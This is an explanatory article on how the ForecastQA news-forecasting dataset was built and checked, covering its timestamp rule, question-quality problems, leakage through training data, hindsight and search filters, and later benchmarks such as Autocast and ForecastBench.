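# ForecastQA: how a 2021 dataset for testing event forecasting from news was built

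## The problem and the first version of May 2020

ForecastQA is a set of 10,392 questions about news events of 2019. Researchers use it to test how well a computer model can forecast events by reading the news. Each question is either yes-no or multiple-choice and has a date. The model may read only articles that appeared before that date, so it has to forecast the answer even though the event is now in the past.

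Two groups at the University of Southern California built the ForecastQA dataset: the INK Lab, which works on language processing, and the Information Sciences Institute. The first version of their paper, *ForecastQA*, went online on 2 May 2020, and three revisions followed, the last on 8 June 2021. Jin, Khanna and colleagues (2021) presented the final version at that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language processing.

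The first version had three authors and presented the questions as a test of reasoning about time. Forecasting became the stated task only in September 2020, when four more authors joined.

### Forecasting from coded events

Most earlier work on automated forecasting relied on structured data, meaning data in fixed fields. Some of this work used time series, such as a stock's daily price. Other work used databases of coded events, in which software has reduced each event in the news to a short record of who did what to whom, and when. Two large ones are ICEWS (the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System) and GDELT (the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone).

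Woojeong Jin and Xiang Ren, two of the three original authors of ForecastQA, had already built a forecasting model on such databases, called RE-Net. Jin, Qu and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Event Network*, wrote each event as a quadruple (s, r, o, t): a subject, a relation, an object and a time. To forecast is then to fill in a blank. Given (s, r, ?, t), with t later than anything in the data, the model ranks the candidates for the missing object. It does so by breaking the probability of an event into parts. It estimates how likely each subject is to act at all, given the events of the preceding time steps, then what that subject is likely to do, then to whom:

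p(s, r, o | past) = p(s | past) × p(r | s, past) × p(o | s, r, past)

The model treats events in the same time step as independent of one another, given the past. To predict events several steps ahead, it samples a set of likely events for the next step, adds them to the record as if they had happened, and repeats.

A method like this can forecast only what the codes can express. In May 2019 the US government announced up to $16 billion in aid for farmers hurt by the trade dispute with China. As a quadruple, the announcement might read (US government, provides economic aid to, farmers, 23 May 2019). The amount, the payment schedule and the condition that later payments would depend on the state of the market appear only in the text. Anyone trying to forecast in May what would happen to the money in November would want to know that condition.

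### Questions whose answers are not on the page

Language models could already answer questions about a text, but unlike forecasting questions, these could be answered from facts in the text. In SQuAD, a dataset that Stanford researchers released in 2016, crowd workers wrote questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, and the answer to each is a phrase in the paragraph. HotpotQA, from 2018, is harder because the model has to combine facts from more than one Wikipedia article.

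When a dataset does not supply the passage, the system has to find it first. In this step, called retrieval, a search program picks the articles most relevant to the question from a collection and passes them to the model that answers. The answering models in the ForecastQA experiments build on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT first learns general patterns of language by filling in missing words across a very large body of text. Researchers then train it further on examples of a particular task, in this case questions with their correct answers.

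Forecasting questions do not fit this pattern, since an article from before an event cannot report its outcome. On the project's web page, Jin and colleagues write that models "must make an educated guess". The retrieval step has to find articles that are relevant to the outcome but do not contain it, which is a vaguer target than an answer. The model then has to work out how the events in those articles are related, in time and by cause and effect, before choosing an answer.

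### Outcomes nobody has yet

ForecastQA describes an obstacle to training such a model. BERT learns a task from examples with known answers, usually thousands of them, but a question about the future has no known answer yet.

One way round this is to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes. The Information Sciences Institute was doing this with SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events), a system that paired non-expert human forecasters with machine models. IARPA, a research agency that serves the US intelligence community, funded it. Morstatter, Galstyan and colleagues (2019), in *SAGE*, describe a format in which every problem was a multiple-choice question about a future event, such as whether Pakistan would carry out or suffer an acknowledged military attack before 1 February 2019. Forecasters spread probabilities over the choices, and the system later scored them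 with the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the probabilities and what happened. Mesch (2020), in *It's Not Magic, It's Science*, recounts one case in which forecasters predicted in April that North Korea would test a missile before July, and the launch came in May.

Questions like these are good tests because nobody can look up the answer, but they are scarce. SAGE had collected forecasts on just over 450 of them by the time of the 2019 paper. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports an eight-month trial in which 1,085 people worked on 398 questions. Few questions had resolved in the first months, so the machine models had little to learn from. About 45 percent of the questions corresponded to a single time series, such as an interest rate, and for those the team could run standard statistical models. For the rest,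 which most needed someone to read the news, the team tried several approaches, including one that drew on ICEWS events, but these either covered very few questions or forecast poorly.

ForecastQA avoids the wait for outcomes by using events that have already happened. A crowd worker reads an article from 2019 and writes a question about an event in it, as though the event were still in the future. The article supplies the correct answer. The model has no access to that article (the gold article) or to anything else that appeared too late. Building a dataset of ten thousand questions this way is mostly a matter of paying people to write them.

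A result is a forecast, though, only if the model sees no later articles and the question was still open at the time. The first version had a rule for excluding later articles but did much less to ensure that the question was still open.

### What the first version contained

In the first version of *ForecastQA*, Jin, Kim and Ren (2020) compared their dataset with SQuAD, HotpotQA and other question answering datasets. They wanted to test reasoning about time. News suits that purpose better than Wikipedia because every article has a date, and what an article implies about a later month can depend on when it appeared.

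The dataset held 10,217 questions: 5,704 yes-no and 4,513 multiple-choice. After the workers wrote the questions, an automatic filter screened them using fixed rules, and no second group of people reviewed those that passed. Fixed rules take little effort to apply, give consistent results and can check a question's form well enough. But deciding whether an attentive newspaper reader would already have known the answer requires judgement, so later versions added a round of checking by crowd workers.

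Each question named a date, and the model could use only articles published before that date. The wording of a question therefore determined both its subject and which articles the model could use. If a worker wrote "July" in a question, the model could use every article from May and June, regardless of what those articles reported.

For 883 of the questions, about 9 percent, workers also picked out the relevant articles. When a model gets one of these questions wrong, the annotations can help show whether retrieval missed the right article or the model had the article and failed to use it.

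### Farm aid in July

An example in the paper's appendix shows what these rules allow. The question asks whether President Trump will offer farmers aid around July, and an article of 24 May 2019 reports his $16 billion package for them. The model may read the article because it was published before July.

By 24 May little was left to predict, because the payments and their timetable were already public. The day before, the US Department of Agriculture, or USDA (2019), had announced programmes worth up to $16 billion, including $14.5 billion in direct payments to producers. The first payments would begin in late July or early August, after farmers had finished reporting their crops in mid-July. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2019) of the same day gave the date as July. A model could therefore answer "yes" by matching the announcement to a month.

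Some uncertainty remained, because payments can be delayed. USDA (2019) was still publishing details of the package on 25 July, and a Congressional Research Service report, *Farm Policy*, records that the first payments started in August. But the question is too loose to distinguish someone who foresaw the delay from someone who never considered it, because it is about an offer rather than a payment, and "around July" could easily include August.

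Jin, Kim and Ren's example is reasonable for their stated purpose. Connecting a report from May with a plan for July requires some reasoning about time, but almost no forecasting.

A much better question about the same package would have been whether the second round of payments would go out before the end of November. In May, USDA had said that a second and a third round would depend on market conditions and trade opportunities. The department had not yet decided, so nobody could have found the answer in the May announcement. A reader in May would have had to think about the trade talks with China, crop prices, and perhaps how a president treats farmers a year before an election. On 15 November, USDA announced that the second round would start three days later. A limit on publication dates cannot separate the two questions, because they differ in what the worker chose to ask, and only a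 check on the questions themselves can catch that.

### The change of September 2020

The second version, of 25 September 2020, presented the task as forecasting. According to the abstract of the final text, the date limit leaves less information available, so "a model has to make a forecasting judgement". The limit was one feature among several in a test of reasoning about time, but a test of forecasting depends on it entirely, so a question like the one about farm aid becomes a defect.

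Rahul Khanna, Dong-Ho Lee, Fred Morstatter and Aram Galstyan joined the paper with this version. Morstatter and Galstyan came from SAGE, which Galstyan led. Both had also worked with coded events. With Mirtaheri, Abu-El-Haija and other colleagues, they used ICEWS in *Tensor-based method for temporal geopolitical event forecasting* (2019) to predict interactions that had not necessarily occurred before.

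The author list does not show whether the newcomers were responsible for the new direction. Jin and Ren had been forecasting events with RE-Net since 2019, and both co-wrote the full account of SAGE that Benjamin and colleagues published in 2023. That account mentions ForecastQA as part of an emerging line of work that forecasts from text, whereas SAGE had relied mainly on time series.

Two more revisions followed, in January and June 2021. The final dataset has only 175 more questions than the first, but by then crowd workers had checked whether its questions were real forecasting questions.

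## How the questions were written and checked, 2020 to 2021

Jin and colleagues wanted forecasting questions that were "tractable, but not trivial", meaning that someone could make a sensible guess at the answer but nobody could know it yet. The final ACL version of the paper describes how they tried to get thousands of such questions from crowd workers with no particular experience of forecasting.

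### The news collection

The articles came from LexisNexis, a commercial news archive. Some were not in English or came from outlets the team thought unreliable, so the team chose 21 sources by hand. They also kept only articles from 2015 to 2019, which left 509,776. Workers wrote questions from the 2019 articles, while models search the whole collection, so the earlier articles serve as background. Using 2019 for the questions also means that BERT, which dates from 2018, cannot have learned the events in training.

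The sources are less varied than one would expect from their number. Four belong to CNN, three to NPR and three to the Washington Post, and most of the others are New York or London papers. One, US Official News, redistributes press releases from government offices. A model forecasting an event in Ghana will therefore be given mostly American and British reports about it.

### What the workers wrote

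The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each worker received a random article from 2019 and had to imagine it had just appeared. One sample article, dated 10 November 2019, reports that Scottish universities' attempts to admit more students from poor postcodes mostly help the better off. The worker had to write a question whose answer people could have guessed before 10 November but not known for certain.

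Each question had to include a time phrase, such as "in November 2019" or "by November 2019". The instructions ruled out "before", probably because a question about what will happen before November would give the model access to all the news from October, when the event was reported.

The worker also had to mark the sentence in the gold article that gives the answer (the evidence sentence). Jin, Kim and Ren had added this requirement in the first version to control lazy workers, since it is hard to point to the sentence without reading the article. It also guarantees that the question has an answer. The researchers encouraged workers to use their own words instead of copying phrases, which makes it harder for a model to find the answer by matching text.

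Finally, the worker gave the answer and, for multiple-choice questions, three wrong choices, called distractors. Workers made up the distractors from their own knowledge, and the team encouraged them to use a search engine to find better ones.

The first version included both kinds of question for variety and described multiple choice as the harder kind, because the model has to judge each choice. The later versions kept multiple choice, which makes forecasts easier to score. A model can spread its probability over the choices and receive a Brier score, as SAGE's forecasters did. With free answers, someone would first have to decide which ones count as correct.

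The disadvantage is that the list gives the model the possible outcomes, while a real forecaster has to think of them first. Good distractors are also hard to write. A question in the first version asks what will help provide access to vital medicines in Africa by October 2019. The correct answer is "new technologies", because an article from April describes drones delivering medicines in Ghana. The distractors are infrastructure, health workers and basic medical care, all of which also help.

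### Two tests of a forecasting question

After writing a question, the worker had to imagine asking it on any day before the article appeared and make two judgments. The first was whether anyone could make an educated guess. The second was whether a few people, other than those mentioned in the article, could answer with complete certainty. The team kept the question only if the worker answered yes to the first and no to the second. The first test is meant to exclude questions that no evidence bears on, such as which ticket will win a raffle, and the second to exclude questions whose answer is already known.

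People who have just read about an outcome are poorly placed to judge how obvious it was, so the team added a separate verification round in which three crowd workers judged each question. The workers saw the question and its date, and had to judge it as if they did not yet know the outcome. The question in the sample form is where the accounting firm KPMG will hold its growth summit by November 2019. Verifiers had to imagine being asked this on 31 October 2019, with access to all the news published up to then.

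The verifiers applied the same two tests as the writer, but the second was worded differently. The writer had judged whether a few people could be certain of the answer, whereas the verifiers judged whether a person could find articles that settled it. This is an improvement, because KPMG's event planners must have known the venue for months, but the question is still valid if no newspaper had reported it.

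The team dropped a question if most of the verifiers thought that no educated guess was possible or that published articles already settled the answer. In response to a third question, about the date, a single verifier could move a question's timestamp back or have it thrown out. Verification removed 31 percent of the questions and left 10,392, so the team must have started with about 15,000, or about one and a half times the number in the first version.

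These questions had already passed their writers' own screening, so the second opinion made a difference. But the form only required verifiers to judge what somebody could find in the news, which they could do without searching. Someone who had never heard of KPMG's summit could reasonably suppose that nobody had written about it.

### The final count

The final dataset has 5,903 yes-no questions and 4,489 multiple-choice questions. The team used 8,210 of them to train models, 1,090 to compare designs during development and 1,092 for the final test.

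The text of the ACL version also gives 5,704 yes-no and 4,513 multiple-choice questions as the numbers left after verification, but these are the first version's totals from before verification. The breakdown of answer types in *ForecastQA* confirms the newer figures, putting yes-no questions at 56.8 percent. This fits 5,903 out of 10,392, while the older numbers would give 55.8 percent. Most likely someone updated the table and missed this sentence in the text.

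### Questions that should have failed

Jin and colleagues print several examples that do not meet the standard they set. One asks how old the tennis player Coco Gauff will be in July 2019. An article from October 2018 gives her age as 14, and another from 27 June 2019 gives it as 15. Her birthday must lie between those dates, so she will still be 15 in July. Answering the question requires combining two articles, but it fails the second test because a reader at the end of June could be certain of the answer.

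Another question is when summer will end "by September 2019". The evidence is that Labor Day weekend informally ends the American summer, and Labor Day is always in September.

A third question asks what wild animal people will find on the Outer Banks, a chain of islands off North Carolina, in September 2019. The choices are horses, cows, turtles and donkeys. In January, Senator Thom Tillis had introduced a bill to protect the wild horses there. The paper's reasoning is that the bill will lead people to protect the horses, so they will still be there in September. But the bill had only been introduced, and the horses had lived on the islands for centuries without it. Sea turtles also nest on those beaches, so "turtles" is arguably correct too.

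These three examples first appeared in May 2020. The ACL version prints them again, but verification may have removed them from the dataset in between. A question about who will host the 2020 Olympics "by July 2019" appears to have passed verification, because it is among 50 test-set mistakes by the best model that Jin and colleagues analyzed. The International Olympic Committee had chosen Tokyo in 2013. The model answered Hong Kong, which Jin and colleagues attributed to a lack of common sense, since a model has to know that Tokyo is in Japan. They may well be right, but if so, the question tests geography rather than forecasting. The same analysis mentions a question about Roger Federer's age in August 2019.

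A question about Xiyue Wang has the opposite problem, because nobody knew the answer even after the gold article had appeared. It asks how long Wang, an American graduate student imprisoned in Iran, will remain there from August 2019. The evidence is the ten-year sentence he received in August 2016, so the expected answer is presumably seven years. Iran released him in a prisoner exchange in December 2019. The dataset's articles ended in November, so the answer could only be based on a newspaper's report of his sentence, and a forecaster who correctly predicted an early release would have been marked wrong.

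### Better questions, and what they require

Other examples are much closer to what the team wanted. One asks what Angela Merkel's government will agree to support with a $60 billion package in September 2019, and offers climate policies, infrastructure, immigration policies and health care. The right answer is climate policies, and someone who had followed German politics that summer could make a good case for it but not be sure of it. Another asks how long the US will be holding Mexican asylum seekers by April 2019. No single report from before April answers that, so the reader has to put several in order and judge where the policy is heading.

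The team labelled the kinds of reasoning needed to answer 100 of the questions and found an average of 2.7 per question. Of these questions, 66 require recognising a paraphrase, 46 require recognising a synonym or a reference to something mentioned earlier, and 36 require world knowledge. About 32 require inference from past events, the kind of reasoning closest to forecasting.

Answering the questions mostly takes ordinary reading, and about a third of them also involve some forecasting. That share is probably too high, because it includes the question about wild horses.

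Jin and colleagues also seem to have reused the sample from May 2020 for the analysis in the ACL version. The figures in the first version are much lower, for example 24.44 percent for paraphrase, because they are shares of all the labels, but multiplying them by 2.7 gives the ACL percentages almost exactly. If the sample is the same, the analysis describes the questions before verification and cannot show whether verification increased the share of real forecasting questions.

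### Questions from forecasting tournaments

In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) report that a high percentage of ForecastQA's questions were nonsensical or ambiguous, but they give no figure. One of their examples asks how many people "the Representative of an internet" will speak to by September 2019. Another asks whether an article in July 2019 will say that there were no volunteers in 2016. Zou and colleagues attribute these problems to the workers' lack of forecasting experience and to missing context.

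The checking procedure probably contributed. Both tests covered what people could have known, not whether the question made sense. Verifiers who did not understand a question could answer "I'm not sure", but as Jin and colleagues describe the rule, a question was removed only if a majority answered "no" on the first test or "yes" on the second. A question that none of the three verifiers understood could therefore stay in the dataset.

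Zou and colleagues built their own dataset, Autocast, without crowd workers. They collected 6,707 questions from three public forecasting tournaments: Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell. Experienced forecasters had written the questions, with background information and exact terms for deciding the outcome. One question is how many vacancies will arise on the US Supreme Court in 2021, with the choices 0, 1, 2, and 3 or more. Exactly one of these choices has to be true, unlike the four choices in the question about improving access to medicines in Africa. The tournaments also provide the forecasts that people made at the time.

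But using tournament questions again means waiting for outcomes. Only 3,722 of the questions had resolved, so ForecastQA has nearly three times as many with known answers. Some of the rest concern events decades away. Zou and colleagues could use the unresolved questions for training, with human forecasts in place of outcomes, but not for testing.

### Questions written by language models

More recent projects have gone back to writing questions from news articles, but with language models instead of crowd workers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, needed far more questions than tournaments could provide. They had DeepSeek v3 write three questions about each of 248,321 articles, or 744,963 in total. A second model, Llama-4-Maverick, checked them, and 52,183 questions, about 7 percent, remained after all the filters. The training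 set cost $2,200 to make.

The model answers these questions in its own words instead of choosing from a list. Chandak and colleagues point out that a model can get half of yes-no questions right with bad reasoning, which training then rewards. They also argue that the most important events are often those nobody would have thought to list. Another language model checks whether each answer matches the correct one, so free answers are no longer much harder to mark than fixed choices.

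ForecastQA's two tests remain mainly as instructions to the model that writes the questions. The model is told to ask about something a person could reasonably have predicted before the article appeared, and not to ask about facts that were already known. For the training questions, no later step really checks either point. The second model checks that the question is about the future, that the article answers it and that only one answer is correct. It counts a question as valid for forecasting if at least one day separates its opening date from its resolution date.

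A question about the 2020 Olympics would pass that check, and a very similar question did. A sample question in Chandak and colleagues is which country will host COP30, the UN climate conference of November 2025. The dataset contains only questions that resolve after the start of 2024, but governments had already confirmed Brazil as the host in December 2023.

However, the machine filters are stricter about clarity than the human verifiers were. Sixty percent of the candidates failed the first check, most often because the article did not settle the answer unambiguously. More than 40 percent of the questions selected after that contained the answer, although the instructions prohibited it, and the second model had to rewrite or reject them. ForecastQA's verifiers did not have to check for either problem.

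Chandak and colleagues checked their test set more carefully, cutting it from 1,000 questions to 302. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model with web search, first tried to answer each question, and they dropped those it could not answer. The model then searched for the earliest date on which each question had resolved. ForecastQA's second test was similar but did not involve an actual search. The researchers then reviewed the remaining questions by hand and rejected any whose answer was already settled or widely known, or for which the article reported only a plan. The rule against known answers excludes the Olympics question, and the rule against plans would probably have excluded the one about Xiyue Wang's sentence.

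Two projects from 2026 are also automating the work. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) draws on about 18.8 million news articles from March 2025 to May 2026, dates them carefully, and screens its events for content that gives away the outcome. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) evaluates its machine-written questions by how they resolve. An estimated 3.9 percent had to be annulled, against about 8 percent historically on Metaculus, so it seems that people no longer need to write the questions for the wording to be clear. Larger models also did better on the questions than smaller ones from the same family, which the paper interprets as evidence that intelligence and effort improve performance on them. This evidence is weaker, because larger models would also be better at recalling facts, such as the host of the Olympics.

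## The timestamp rule and its leaks

ForecastQA's limit on what a model can read comes down to two conditions. The model may read an article A only if the article appeared before the question's date, or timestamp, written t_Q:

t_A < t_Q

The gold article has to fall on the other side:

t_gold ≥ t_Q

The project page for *ForecastQA* describes the timestamp as "the last possible date where the question remains a forecasting question".

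In the first version, the month named in the question determined how recent the news available to the model could be. The ACL version instead sets each question's timestamp to the first day of the month in which its gold article appeared. For example, the article about Scottish universities is from 10 November 2019, so a question written from it gets the timestamp 1 November, and the model can read news up to 31 October.

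### Earlier reports of the same outcome

Using the gold article's own date, 10 November, as the timestamp would be simpler and would hide that article, but not a report of the same findings in another newspaper on 8 November. Going back to the first of the month removes nine more days of news, and with them most reports of this kind. The size of the margin depends on when the gold article was published. An article from 30 November has a margin of 29 days, while one from 1 November has none. If the 1 November article describes something that happened on 31 October, the model may have access to reports of it published that day.

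Some outcomes are public for months before the gold article mentions them, and Jin and colleagues relied on the verifiers to catch these. The third question on the verification form was about the date. In the KPMG example, a verifier who thought older news already settled where the summit would be could pick a date one, three, six or twelve months earlier, when the question would still have been open, or answer that there was no recent date. The team removed the question if any of the three verifiers gave that last answer, and otherwise used the earliest date any of them had picked.

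In an invented example, two of three verifiers think that no newspaper has named the venue, so they leave the date unchanged. The third believes that one named it in September. Moving the date back one month would still let the model see that report, so this verifier chooses three months. That vote moves the timestamp from 1 November to 1 August 2019, and the model can't use any news from August, September or October.

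One person can thus overrule two. This is reasonable because a mistake by the third verifier about September would only make the question harder than necessary, while keeping the date when the other two are wrong would let the model look up the answer.

But this check works only if at least one verifier suspects that the answer was already known. Moving the question about the 2020 Olympics back by twelve months would not have helped, because the host had been known for years. A single answer of "no recent date" would have removed the question, so apparently none of its verifiers gave one.

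### Dates that do not add up

The versions of the paper differ on how the team set the timestamp. In the second version, it is the first day of the month before the gold article's month. The article of 10 November would then give a timestamp of 1 October, and the last news the model can read would always be at least a month older than the gold article. In the third and fourth versions, the timestamp is the first day of the gold article's own month.

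If the team changed the rule itself, the model gained a month of recent news, which is the most useful kind and also the most likely to contain the outcome. But the KPMG form already appears in the second version, and its verifiers imagine it is 31 October for a question about November. That fits the later rule, so the team may have corrected the description without changing the dates.

A second discrepancy, the paper's count of 218 distinct timestamps, is harder to reconcile with either rule. The gold articles run from January to November 2019, so the later rule allows 11 possible dates before verification. Verifiers could move a date back by up to a year, which adds the 12 months of 2018, for a maximum of 23. Either many questions have timestamps that the published rule cannot produce, or the figure is wrong. The ACL version also gives two different date ranges. Users of the dataset would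 need to count the timestamps in the data files before relying on a margin of any particular length.

### Outcomes learned in training

Even with the right dates, the timestamp rule controls only what a model reads during the test. The model may also have read about an event in training, and hiding later articles doesn't remove that information. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes feature leakage, where the data supplied for a forecast includes something that was not yet available, from parametric leakage, where the information is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

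Jin and colleagues knew of this problem, so they chose BERT, which predates the events. RoBERTa and ALBERT, two stronger models built on BERT's design, were already available when the team ran its experiments. The team left both out of the main results because the models' training text ran past January 2019, when the questions begin.

That was perhaps more cautious than necessary. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a model cannot have learned anything that happened after its release. RoBERTa came out in July 2019 and ALBERT in September, so neither could have learned the answers to the questions about October and November. If the test questions are spread evenly over the year, about 200 of them cover those two months, which is enough for a rough comparison.

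No such subset exists for today's models, because their training text extends years past 2019. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) describes the same problem with models that read statements by the US central bank. Given a 2021 statement, a model trained on commentary from 2021 and 2022 can recall from its training text that inflation rose, rather than infer from the statement that it will. Zou and colleagues gave a similar warning about using Autocast with models trained on text from after mid-2021. Chandak and colleagues expect every fixed forecasting dataset to lose value in this way as newer models replace older ones.

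The model need not have seen the question itself. Newspapers, encyclopedias and blogs mentioned Angela Merkel's climate package for years after September 2019, and any of that text can give the answer away. Nor does the model have to remember the outcome clearly. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a leaky forecast as a mixture of an honest forecast and the outcome:

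P = (1 − w) × P_honest + w × Y

Here Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and w is the share of the outcome that the model has absorbed. Suppose a model without leakage would have given climate policies a 40 percent chance. Its Brier score, where lower is better, would be (0.4 − 1)², or 0.36. With w at one half, the forecast rises to 70 percent and the score falls by three quarters, to 0.09. In general, leakage removes a share w(2 − w) of the error the model would otherwise have made, so the distortion is largest for surprising outcomes that the training text covered well.

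The formula assumes that leaked information always pulls the forecast towards the truth. This is usually plausible, though some leaked text will be misleading.

Researchers commonly check for such leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date its training text ends. Zhang and Stadie tried a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so no outcome could have leaked. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions. A model legitimately knows more about the period close to its cutoff, which produces the same pattern as leakage. Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores alone cannot distinguish this knowledge from leakage, however many questions there are.

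One proposed way to measure the leak is to look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, since error should rise gradually if there is no leak. Another is to compare the model's change in performance across the cutoff with that of a second model whose training data cannot include any of the outcomes. Both methods need questions from after the cutoff, and ForecastQA has none for a current model. A third technique, asking the same question in many paraphrases, can detect partial memorization but cannot measure it, and it fails when the model has completely memorized the outcome.

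It is less clear how far leakage inflates scores. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage, at the cutoffs they tested, in five models whose scores looked suspicious on the usual check, though they found one clear sign of it elsewhere. These results offer little reassurance about ForecastQA, because events just before a cutoff have had little time to accumulate coverage, while those of 2019 have had years.

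The dataset still works for models whose training text ends before 2019. *Reading or Remembering?* uses a family of models with successive fixed cutoffs, and the dataset could fairly test a model from such a family with a cutoff at the end of 2018. The score would be some evidence about the forecasting method, but little evidence of what current models can do.

### Questions written with hindsight

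One ForecastQA question is "Who will drop Japan as a trading partner in August 2019?" In July 2019, the most sensible forecast would have been that nobody would, but the question rules that out because its writer already knew that somebody had. The answer is presumably South Korea, which announced that August that it would take Japan off its list of trusted trading partners. It was harder to forecast whether any country would act than to choose which one. Once a forecaster knows that some country will act, South Korea is a fairly easy choice, because Japan had restricted exports to it in July.

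Timestamps cannot prevent leaks that come from the question itself rather than from an article. Some of the better questions also have this problem. The one about Merkel's government reveals that there will be an agreement in September and that it will cost $60 billion.

Paleka and colleagues trace the problem to the news, which seldom reports that something did not happen. One machine-written question they criticize, from a dataset by Hui Dai and colleagues, asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked that beforehand. A forecaster should very confidently answer no, unless they know that the question came from a news article, in which case they should answer yes.

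To see how far such clues go, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to answer questions without any articles. It reached up to 80 percent on the four-choice questions from the same dataset, where guessing gives 25. When they generated new questions with a better model and better instructions, it still reached 55 percent. On yes-no questions that people had asked before the event on Metaculus and a similar website, Manifold, it reached 55 and 59 percent, where guessing gives 50. Hindsight may not explain the whole difference between the four-choice and yes-no results, since badly chosen distractors would also help the model.

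A yes-no question can also reveal its answer by being resolved early. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend using a past question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. Their example is a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Anyone who sees it in a set of resolved questions in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

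ForecastQA can have the reverse problem. An article from 10 November can show that something has happened in November, but rarely that something will not happen by the 30th. Workers can still write questions with the answer "no", such as one about an election that a candidate has already lost, but the article supports a narrower range of these. If "yes" and "no" questions therefore differ in style or subject, a model can learn to tell them apart without learning to forecast.

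Asking whether any country would remove Japan from its trade list would have fixed the Japan question. To write such a question, the writer has to think of what else might have happened, and the article is little help with that. Some projects have added altered versions of their questions with the opposite answer, but Paleka and colleagues found that many of these were still too specific for anyone to have asked in advance.

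### Search engines and the date limit

ForecastQA's models search a fixed collection of dated newspaper articles. Many later systems search the web instead and use the search engine's date filter to limit results to pages from before a certain day. This gives them far more text, but the date limit is much less reliable.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved questions from Metaculus. For each question they ran 10 to 20 searches, limited to pages from before the question opened, and a language model judged whether the pages contained later information. At least one page gave away the answer for 41 percent of the questions on Google and 55 percent on DuckDuckGo. The model agreed with human reviewers on about three quarters of a sample of 134 pages, but most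 disagreements were between neighbouring grades of severity.

Some of the pages had changed since publication. A Google search for pre-November 2021 news about North Korean missile tests returned a database first published in 2017 whose owners had kept adding launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article that had nothing recent in its text but appeared beside a link to a story about a December 2023 launch. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, so a program that checks the date printed on the page would have let it through.

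El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on forecasts. They took 93 yes-no questions from 2025 for which at least one page revealed the answer, and gave the pages to gpt-oss-120b, a model whose training had ended earlier. With the pages that leaked most, its average Brier score was 0.108. With only the clean pages it was 0.242, and with no pages it was 0.244. Answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25. In this experiment, nearly all the apparent benefit of searching therefore came from the leak. The effect over a whole set of questions would be smaller, because the answer had leaked for all 93 of these.

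Leaks are more common for older questions. About 46 percent of the pages returned for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27 percent for 2025 on Google. A system with web search would probably encounter leaks at least as often on a ForecastQA question from 2019 as on one from 2021.

Even a search engine with perfect dates would rank old pages using what people have learned since. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic. This ranking gives a model a clue that the institute will matter. Removing pages that contain obvious later information does not correct the ranking. It can also remove pages whose original versions would have misled the forecaster, which makes the forecaster look better than it is.

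ForecastQA's older design is safer here if the archive stores articles as they first appeared. Chandak and colleagues have returned to a similar design, using monthly snapshots of news pages. Paleka and colleagues also suggest searching with a program that only matches and counts words, because it has not learned which topics later became important. They acknowledge that it may find worse articles.

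### Asking before the outcome exists

Asking about events that have not happened yet closes all three leaks, because the outcome cannot be in the training text or on any web page, and the person who writes the question does not know it either. SAGE did this before ForecastQA existed. ForecastBench, which Ezra Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives models new questions about unresolved events and scores their answers as the outcomes become known. In 2026, Zhang and Stadie took the questions for their test of five leading models from ForecastBench. FutureX, a newer benchmark, also uses unresolved questions.

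Testing a model on questions that resolve after its training period means waiting for the answers, which ForecastQA was meant to avoid. Each new model also needs new questions, because the old ones may have resolved within its training period.

The supply of questions also affects what ForecastBench can test. Paleka and colleagues find fewer obvious leaks in it than in other datasets, but in their breakdown of 6,402 of its questions, about two thirds come from databases and follow a few fixed templates. Half of the 6,402 come from a single database of armed conflicts. These ask, for example, whether a country will see more of some kind of event over 30 days than its average for the preceding 360. Other database questions ask whether a share price will rise. Such questions are easy to produce and score, but they are closer to the time series that ForecastQA was meant to avoid.

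The remaining third come from websites where people are already forecasting the same events. A model that can search the web may copy their forecasts and so match the human crowd without forecasting anything itself. Paleka and colleagues propose giving every model the crowd's forecast and scoring only how much the model improves on it.

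## What the tests on models and people showed

Jin and colleagues gave the same models different things to read, from no articles to the sentence that contains the answer. The models are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but we can learn a good deal about the questions by comparing the scores across these conditions.

### How the models used the news

The team retrieved articles with BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. The models received the ten best matches from before the question's timestamp.

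BERT can read only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, far too few for ten articles. It therefore read the question and choices with one article at a time, and a smaller network combined the ten results in order of publication. Accuracy fell from 59.1 to 56.0 percent when BERT read the articles separately from the question.

In the closed-book test, the model received only the question and its choices, though it had learned from the 8,210 training questions and their answers. In the best model, one part processed the articles, another received only the question, and a final layer combined both results.

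### What ten articles added

Random guessing got 37.8 percent of the test questions right. BERT-large, the bigger of two sizes of BERT, got 57.6 percent without any news and 59.1 percent with ten articles per question. The combined model reached 60.1 percent.

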